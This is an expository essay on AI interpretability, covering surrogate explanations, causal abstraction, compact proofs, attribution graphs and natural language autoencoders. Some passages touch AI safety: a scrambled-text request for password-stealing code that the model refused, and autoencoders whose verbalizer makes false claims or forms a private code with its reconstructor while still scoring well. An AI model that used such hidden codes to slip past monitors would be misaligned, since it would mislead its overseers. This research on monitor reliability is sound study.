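An explanation that gives a single alternative, such as an income of 6, also counts as uninformative if the model could be arbitrarily complex. It settles the outcome at only one point, which a random sample will almost never include. This seems to understate its value to the applicant, who may be able to reach exactly that income. But the applicant needs some assurance that an income of 6.1 wouldn't lead to another refusal. The nearest alternative is more informative, because everyone closer to the applicant than that must also be refused. Here it is an income of about 5.48 and a debt of about 4.52. In practice, programs usually search for alternatives by rough methods that can't guarantee finding the nearest one.

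Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all its decisions only if it is already simple. One of them, Ulrike von Luxburg, made a related argument in a 2023 talk, which the statistics blogger Jessica summarised. SHAP provably gives the right answer for models that add up separate effects, but people can often understand such models without it. When many factors interact, SHAP averages over a vast number of combinations, and the average is hard to interpret.

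### Models that need no surrogate

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read directly. For example, a program called CORELS produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model that added up separate effects performed just as well and won a prize.

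Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results. For many datasets, many different models are about equally accurate, and a large and varied collection of models is likely to include a simple one. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The argument makes it plausible that a simple and accurate model often exists, but doesn't prove it for any particular task.

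Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate readable models are. The case for at least the weaker rule is strong where the data consist of a few meaningful factors, as in lending. The bank in the example has no excuse for sending out an approximation from LIME, since its actual formula is shorter. But replacing a model doesn't explain the decisions the old one already made. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about one defendant, so the three-rule model can't explain why COMPAS gave that person a high score.

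Rudin's best examples involve tables of data, and language is much harder. No short list of rules comes close to doing what a language model does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make only part of the model readable. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to pass its results through a layer of concepts just before it chooses a word. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts and trained the model to use them. The score $\ell_y$ for each possible next token $y$ is then an exact sum:

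$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part the concepts don't account for. This sum is a step in the model's own computation, unlike LIME's weighted sum, which approximates a model from outside. Changing a concept therefore changes the score by the amount the sum implies.

Steerling-8B's training also deals with the problem of what to put in place of a missing piece of the input. When LIME greys out part of a picture, the result may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may reveal little about how it normally works. Steerling-8B learned to fill in hidden words during training, so researchers can hide a word and measure the effect without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

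The concept layer seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the reduction stayed small and didn't grow, while the models' concepts became easier to interpret. These results are encouraging, but Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as Steerling-8B, and it is uncertain whether the trend continues to that size.

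Madsen and colleagues define "inherently interpretable" carefully. A concept's label can be incomplete. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Then the sum would be correct, but the description would be misleading. Users will see a short list of contributions because nobody can take in all 33,000. That list is still a simplified account, but the program can calculate exactly how much of the score it leaves out.

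The sum also covers only the last step. It can show that the concept "mortgages" raised the score of the word "bank", but not why the model activated "mortgages". That depends on the transformer that computes the concepts. This transformer contains most of the weights, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of it.

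## When a smaller causal model is true of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want a true account, small enough to follow, of the steps inside an ordinary network. Neither a surrogate nor Steerling-8B's final sum describes those steps.

A simplified account of a network doesn't have to be an approximation. In causal abstraction, a smaller causal model can describe a larger one exactly, as Israeli and Goldenfeld's block rules did for cellular automata. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined causal abstraction in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

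### Simplifying before or after an intervention

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the variables before it. A small one might be a diagram with three boxes. To compare it with a network, a researcher needs a translation $\tau$ that turns the network's activations into values of the small model's variables. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening:

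$$\tau\big(N(x, i)\big) = A\big(x, \omega(i)\big)$$

Here $N(x, i)$ is the network's state after it runs on the input $x$ under the intervention $i$, which holds some of its activations at chosen values. $A$ is the small causal model, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the variables of $A$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, restate two further requirements from Beckers and Halpern. Every state of the small model must correspond to some state of the network. A stricter version of the definition also requires each variable to have its own part of the network, so that no neuron serves two variables.

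If the equation holds for every intervention, the small model leaves out detail but contains nothing false. If the two sides are only close, the small model is an approximation, which Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern define separately.

Causal abstraction also allows a looser match between steps than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer definition of mechanistic faithfulness. One variable can summarise thousands of activations, and the account can omit the layers between two variables.

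In the loan network, the small model that combines the two analysts' findings fails this test. It predicts a loan for the applicant with an income of 18 and a debt of 15, but the network refuses that applicant. For applicants with incomes of at least 20, however, a model with the single variable "is $a_1$ above 10?" passes. When a researcher replaces one of these applicants' $a_1$ with the value from another, the network refuses the loan exactly when the copied value is above 10.

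### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network outputs the sum of three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and one inner unit computes part of that sum. According to one account, the unit holds $x + y$ and the network then adds $z$. According to another, the unit holds $y + z$ and the network then adds $x$. Both accounts give the right output for every input, so testing outputs alone cannot distinguish them.

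An intervention can. A researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 7) and records the unit's activation, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with the recorded activation in place of the unit's own. The accounts predict different outputs:

$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12 \qquad\qquad 1 + (5 + 7) = 13$$

If the network outputs 12, the second account is false. Both accounts are false if it outputs 16, which means the unit already holds the whole sum, or 6, which means the unit has no effect. The researcher has to choose the inputs carefully, because if the recorded run had been on (2, 5, 4), both accounts would have predicted 10.

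Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. They score an account by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the account's prediction.

Real networks rarely store a variable in a neuron of its own. Suppose one neuron holds $x + y + z$, which is also the output, and another holds $x + y - z$. Neither neuron alone holds $x + y$, but half their sum equals it. On (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 6 and 0, so half their sum is 3. Raising this to 9, the value from (4, 5, 7), while leaving $z$ alone changes the neurons to 12 and 6. The output is then 12, as the first account predicts. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, searches for such combinations automatically. It adjusts a linear translation (one that only adds up multiples of the activations) until the results of the swaps match the small model's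 predictions as often as possible.

### Several accounts that pass the same tests

The swap shows what a particular unit holds, but not which account is right for the whole network if researchers can choose which units to test. Suppose the network keeps $x$, $y$ and $z$ in three separate neurons and adds them all at the end. Copying the first two neurons from the run on (4, 5, 7) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Copying the last two gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Each account passes its own test for any inputs.

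Both accounts are true if they mean only that the output depends on two of the neurons through their sum. In Woodward's terms, the individual values are conditionally irrelevant given the sum. But both are false if they also mean that the network computes a partial sum as a separate step.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the accounts that pass in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still do the task without the rest, and found 85 that worked perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways.

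They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each way of building XOR.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer alternatives, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

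These counts probably overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two accounts as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may do the same calculation twice, and then both accounts are right. Likewise, 85 different circuits can each be sufficient for XOR without contradiction. Perfect scores for two different algorithms in one network are harder to reconcile. Preferring the simplest account didn't narrow the choice to one in their experiments.

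Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, since interchange intervention accuracy checks only part of what causal abstraction requires. The full definition also covers the parts of the network that an account leaves out. They also consider whether an account needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

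In *Evaluating Explanations*, though, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a real conflict. Two teams, led by Bilal Chughtai and Dashiell Stander, studied the same algorithmic task and published explanations of the same model. Both explanations looked valid, but they described mechanisms that can't both be right.

### When the translation does the work

The more freedom researchers have in choosing a translation, the less a good score means. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the translation, any small causal model for a task fits any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

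- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the small model.
- The network gives the correct outputs.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations at each layer completely identify the input, so a translation can work like an enormous lookup table. When a researcher swaps in a value from another run, the translation can supply whichever activations make the network give the predicted output. It could make the adding network output 12 to match the first account or 13 to match the second, regardless of what the network's units hold.

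The theorem establishes that such a translation exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, and sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". Their small causal model had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Each translation was a neural network with up to eight layers.

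With this translation, the small model scored 100% even on Pythia models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the score can't be evidence that they use the small model's variable to choose a name. With a linear translation, by contrast, the small model's score on the largest Pythia model tested rose roughly in step with that model's ability to do the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

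Restricting translations to linear ones would solve the problem if networks always stored information linearly, but there is strong evidence that they sometimes don't. A simple translation may miss information that the network holds, a powerful one may find information that isn't there, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Flexible translations also have practical limits. In a different task, one of the small models stayed at about 50% even with the most flexible translation the researchers tried on that task.

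The translation between the simplified model and the network should count as part of the account. If a three-box diagram fits the network only through an eight-layer translation that no one can follow, the diagram and translation together are not an understandable account. It would also help to run every test on an untrained network, because the trained network's score means little if the untrained one scores just as high.

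### Is there one privileged explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network that generalises well has one privileged explanation, which they call its "ur-explanation". This is the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of what it has learned to represent and how it computes with those representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

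The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for representation. In a model that closes strings in Python code, for example, a pattern of activations represents the type of quotation mark if it carries information about the type, if removing that information makes the model worse at closing strings, and if copying the pattern from another run can make the model mistake one type for the other.

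The argument for an ur-explanation follows a famous argument that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it twice, first to a network's success on new inputs and then to a researcher's account of the network. If the account predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's conditions, it would be a miracle if the account didn't roughly match the structure the network has learned. They conclude that ur-explanations exist and are unique.

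The first step is fairly convincing, but it shows only that there is some structure to find, not that only one account fits it. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network has real structure, yet two different algorithms fit it perfectly. The second step also needs a restriction, since it is unsurprising when a flexible translation passes a test it was trained to pass. The argument works better for an account that a researcher fixes in advance and then tests with a simple translation on new interventions.

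Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter than interchange intervention accuracy, because it requires a match at every layer. In the network with three separate neurons, the only account that predicts every activation is that the network keeps the three numbers apart and adds them at the end. A unique explanation is plausible at that level of detail. However, the most detailed account of any network is its complete trace, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves consider a poor explanation. They also accept that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what those people want to use the explanation for.

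A network's computation can therefore have several true summaries. If two summaries predict different outputs for the same swap, at least one of them is false, and a researcher can find out which. If they make predictions about different swaps, both may be true, and a summary doesn't have to be the single correct one to answer a question about what the output depends on.

### Guarantees from short proofs

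A good account of a network should make it easier to prove things about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this as a test. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

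The researchers worked out how the networks do this. Each transformer has a single attention head, a component that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the inputs are 60, 59, 20 and 5, then 60 gets about 77% of the attention and nearly all the rest goes to 59, so the network gives 60 the highest score.

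Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this account into 102 proof strategies. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a particular network. Where a proof doesn't use any knowledge of some part of the network, it has to assume that this part behaves in the worst possible way. The table gives averages across the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
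| Runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95% |
| Also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | about 2 million | 70% |

Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees, and some guaranteed almost nothing. This is another exception to premise 3, because shortening the proof weakened the conclusion without making it false. For example, "at least 70% accurate" is true of a network that is 99.9% accurate.

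Proofs of about the same length also differed in how tight their guarantees were, depending on how faithful the account was. Some proof strategies treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. This is nearly true, because the pattern related to size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. The larger this ratio was in a network, the tighter the guarantee tended to be. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

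The biggest obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small irregular differences between the account and the network. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. In these transformers, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying each table separately causes only small errors, but their worst-case total is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The researchers could avoid this only by doing the full multiplication, which makes the proof longer.

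They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a short account can explain how a network finds the largest number without explaining why the noise almost never makes the answer wrong. An engineer who wants a guarantee would then need something longer than an account of the mechanism, or have to settle for an argument about what typically happens.

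The networks in this study are tiny, with one layer and no components except attention. The researchers checked the approach on 604 more networks that handle different numbers of inputs. However, they couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insights.

Later work has used compact proofs to judge explanations. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi and Gross, used one to examine the task on which Chughtai's and Stander's teams disagreed. They combined the two teams' explanations into a more complete one and turned it into a proof, which guaranteed high accuracy for some of their networks, but not most. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with three other methods and considered them promising because they take so many explanatory virtues into account.

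### The shortest account that is faithful part by part

To use causal abstraction, a researcher must first propose a small model to test. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the network instead. They propose reorganising it into simpler parts without changing what it does, then describing those parts.

For example, a network might identify both the animal in a picture and its colour. Its neurons may mix the two tasks even though the calculations are independent. An equivalent network with one part for animals and another for colours would be much easier to explain, and the explanation would also apply to the original network's behaviour.

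For an account to be faithful in Gauderis and colleagues' sense, it must describe each part in enough detail for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. Calling a part "a mathematical function" would be true but not detailed enough. Among faithful accounts, they prefer the shortest. The length has three components: the descriptions of the parts, the description of how they connect, and the description of how they relate to concepts that people have. Cutting a network into tiny parts makes each part simple to describe but leaves many connections to describe, so the best account lies somewhere between treating the network as one part and splitting it into billions.

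This is a sensible answer to the problem of overpowered translations, because a complicated translation makes the account longer. But the third cost depends on the reader and is very hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues would use the other two as a substitute, assuming that structures which compress well also tend to make sense to people. They connect this assumption with the weaker form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, according to which people can understand most of what matters in such a system. The theorems of Gauderis and colleagues don't require the principle to be true, but their method is useful only to the extent that the principle is true.

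The tolerance is another difficulty, because small errors in the parts can grow into a large error in the whole, which can't happen when every part is exactly right. Suppose each of the 93 layers of Kimi K3 could enlarge an error from the previous layer by 10%. An error in the first layer could then become more than 6,000 times as large by the last. Real errors may well cancel out instead, but showing this for a particular network raises the problem of structureless noise again. The paper presents a theoretical framework and leaves automating the search to future work.

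### Comparing networks without stating the account

Even if a network has many acceptable accounts, we can still ask whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026) test this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* without first working out how either network works. They count two accounts as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

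Their procedure makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, then checks whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own original more than those of the other network. The networks score 1 if the two resemblances are indistinguishable on average, and 0 if each variant is always closer to its own original.

Sun and Toneva first built transformers by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They tested 100 variants of each algorithm, and networks that shared an algorithm scored high on similarity. The average score was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the measure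 also detected partial similarity.

They then compared language models on naming the person who receives something. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes do this one way and GPT-2 models, an older family from OpenAI, do it another way. The scores matched those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights counted as equivalent, so a researcher could in principle study the small one and apply the account to the large one.

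This could save a lot of work, but someone still has to find an account of the small model. The procedure also depends on earlier research to identify the components that matter for the task. And it measures resemblance with linear translations, so it could miss a non-linear similarity between the networks.

### How much of a network one output uses

A small causal model is more likely to exist if each output depends on only a small part of the network. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large that part is in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using their next-token predictions on about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages.

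The researchers treat a model's work on one passage as a graph, in which each connection carries a list of numbers from one step to another. For a passage of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about five million connections. The method starts at the output and works backwards, each time adding the available connection that carries the largest share of the numbers arriving at its destination. They then switch off the other connections and compare the result with the full model's prediction.

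About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the reduced model recovered the tokens that make up 40% to 60% of the total probability. Getting closer to the full set of probabilities required roughly ten times as many connections or more. The models tended to use more of their connections when they were uncertain or when the most likely word was rare, though both relationships were moderate at best.

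How small an account can be therefore depends on the question, as it did for the loan applicant. Explaining why a token was the most likely may involve only a thousandth of the network. Explaining the exact probabilities the model gave involves far more of it, and a short account of them is much less likely to be exact.

Connections that carry large numbers aren't necessarily the ones that matter, and Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no causal guarantee. It shows that a small part of the network is enough to produce the top prediction, not that the full model relies on that part. A better method might find smaller parts. Even so, 0.1% of five million is 5,000 connections, too many for anyone to keep in mind. To give an account people could understand, researchers would have to group the connections into a few variables, and they would still have to test those variables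 by intervening on the full network.

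## What tools for reading language models keep and lose

Anthropic's researchers do this kind of grouping and testing with diagrams called attribution graphs, which follow the steps from input to output but take a lot of work to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to draw one. In 2026 the company published a second tool, which describes a model's activations in English. These descriptions are easy to read, but each covers only one point in the computation.

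### How researchers draw an attribution graph

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. Since most neurons do several jobs, Ameisen and colleagues train a surrogate for these blocks, made of many more units, called features. Training rewards the surrogate for matching the original blocks' outputs while keeping nearly all the features at zero. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the surrogate has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. A person can often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

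A replacement model is the original model with its neurons swapped for features. It isn't very faithful by itself. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token for only 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term wherever the features get a block's output wrong. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up the difference however wrong the features were.

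The researchers then draw a graph with a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output. The strength of the arrow from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly $s$ feeds into $t$ on this prompt. If $a_s$ is 4 and the weight is 0.5, then $s$ contributes 2 to the input of $t$. The arrows into a feature add up to its whole input, so nothing is lost at this stage except whatever the error terms hide.

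Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program therefore prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. The usual settings remove about nine nodes in ten and leave about one arrow in 500, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. For one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym, stricter pruning had these effects:

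| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by only 0.04, but going from 55 nodes to 27 lowers it by 0.12.

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes, which is the version most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the researchers deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic.

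### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, and then of its capital. The model could do something similar, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

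The graph suggested that the model does both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut also led from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

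In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This resembles the interchange interventions used to test for causal abstraction. The original model produced the answer, even though the features came from the surrogate. If the Texas step existed only in the surrogate, the original model would be unlikely to respond with the capital of the right state.

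The swap shows that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much it contributed to the original answer, so the shortcut may also have contributed. To get clear effects, the researchers usually had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, which is a stronger change than switching them off.

"The model got from Dallas to Austin partly by way of Texas" is therefore a good short explanation. It is an abstraction of the graph, but without the word "partly" it would falsely imply that Texas was the only route.

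### When the missing part is the answer

For other prompts, the graph leaves out what a reader most wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier appearance of "Sally", but doesn't show why the model picked that word over the many others that appeared earlier. In simpler models, attention goes to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt". The graph can't show this kind of reason because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them.

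The same thing happens when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Error terms can also hide what led to a decision. In one case, a user scrambled the capitalization and some of the words in a request for a program that steals passwords, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. The surrogate's training data probably included little text like this. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect short accounts to fail on unusual inputs, as happened here.

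A less obvious problem is that the surrogate can reach the right result by different steps than the original model. When the model is asked which country has Copenhagen as its capital, a more detailed kind of surrogate shows a long chain of Copenhagen features that activate one another. The usual kind replaces the chain with a single step, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model works through the chain, the graph is wrong about the mechanism.

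The version with error terms gives exactly the same output as the original model on the unchanged prompt, so comparing those outputs can't show how differently the two respond to a change. Ameisen and colleagues measured this difference by making the same small change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so predictions about nearby steps are more trustworthy than predictions about distant ones.

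Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the Dallas case and their other examples as successes. These examples refute the claim that no account that people can understand can explain a language model's output, but they don't show that most outputs have such an account.

### Putting activations into words

The second tool is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two modified copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one layer for one token and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the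 pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt list, $\bar{h}$ is the average over many texts, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for averaging the squared distances. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and always guessing $\bar{h}$ scores 0.

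Suppose the list has just one number, which is 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four texts. Guessing the average of 5 each time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. If the reconstructor instead answers 3, 5, 6 and 6, the squared errors are 1, 1, 0 and 4, which add up to 6. The score is then 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A text can get a high score and still leave out what matters for a decision. Suppose one number in the list depends on the topic and accounts for 99% of the variance, while another depends on whether the model is about to refuse a request. A text that described the topic perfectly but didn't mention the refusal would score 0.99.

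The score doesn't require the text to be true, either. If a verbalizer wrote "this is a recipe" for every legal contract and "this is a contract" for every recipe, a reconstructor trained with it would learn the swapped meanings and rebuild the activations just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction score makes the text readable or connects its meaning to the activations.

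They rely on a good starting point instead. Before the main training, the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably need to consider to predict the next word. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the way those guesses are written.

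The resulting texts mix true and false claims. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer might get the subject right but name a source that isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

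### A verbalizer trained on falsehoods

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner tested what happens when the starting guesses are wrong. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and varied only the texts that the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from at the start. They ran Anthropic's published code on 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. With normal guesses, their autoencoder scored 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's.

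Two of the experiments were encouraging. In the first, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of ancient Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within the first 12% of the main training. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each guess. After 200 steps of training, only 0.6% of the verbalizer's texts still mentioned the city. The verbalizer has limited space, and remarks about Carthage don't help the reconstructor, so training removes them.

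The third experiment had a much worse result. Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify what a language model would need to consider, and then to write related nonsense in which every statement was false. Claude mostly did so, but it still tended to quote the snippet's last word correctly.

After training, the researchers collected the verbalizers' texts for 1,000 new snippets. Another Claude model divided the texts into claims and scored each claim against the snippet, giving partial credit to claims that were partly right. Zhang and Turner call a claim that is right about the snippet "plausible" because nobody knows for certain what the activations contain.

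| Starting guesses | Score before main training | Final score | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions rebuilt the activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made its claims slightly more plausible and the normal autoencoder's claims considerably less plausible.

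One snippet was about exercise equipment and broke off partway through the word "exercise". Both verbalizers mentioned exercise and correctly quoted the last fragment, "exer". The normal verbalizer described the text as marketing for rehabilitation, which was partly right. The one that started from falsehoods wrongly described it as being about a book.

Explanations with so many false claims can still score well, probably for two reasons. First, a few true details may be enough, especially the last word. When Zhang and Turner trained a verbalizer using only the final paragraph of each normal guess, which is about that word, it still scored 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in the recipes and contracts example.

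The experiment used one fairly small and old model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 and the one for Qwen scored 0.70, so the score isn't a good way to compare how truthful two verbalizers are.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. For a published Qwen autoencoder, this noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that Dingeto knew the activations contained. But paraphrasing the texts changed the reconstruction score little, while hiding the important words lowered it sharply, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general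 subject.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the pair developed a private code in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of such codes, but this kind of test can't show that what the text says is true.

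These results suggest that preserving enough information does not guarantee that a simplified account is explanatory. A false text can preserve much of the information if the reconstructor can decode the falsehoods, but it will mislead a human reader who takes the words at face value.

### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Even a true text about a model's state may fail to explain anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, uses the philosophical distinction between picking something out and describing its role to object to the whole method. In their example, a text describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state. Only the second would explain the model's output, because it describes what the state does.

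The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might also leave it unchanged. If the second part does affect the score, the effect depends on how much closer it brings the rebuilt activations to the originals, not on whether it is true.

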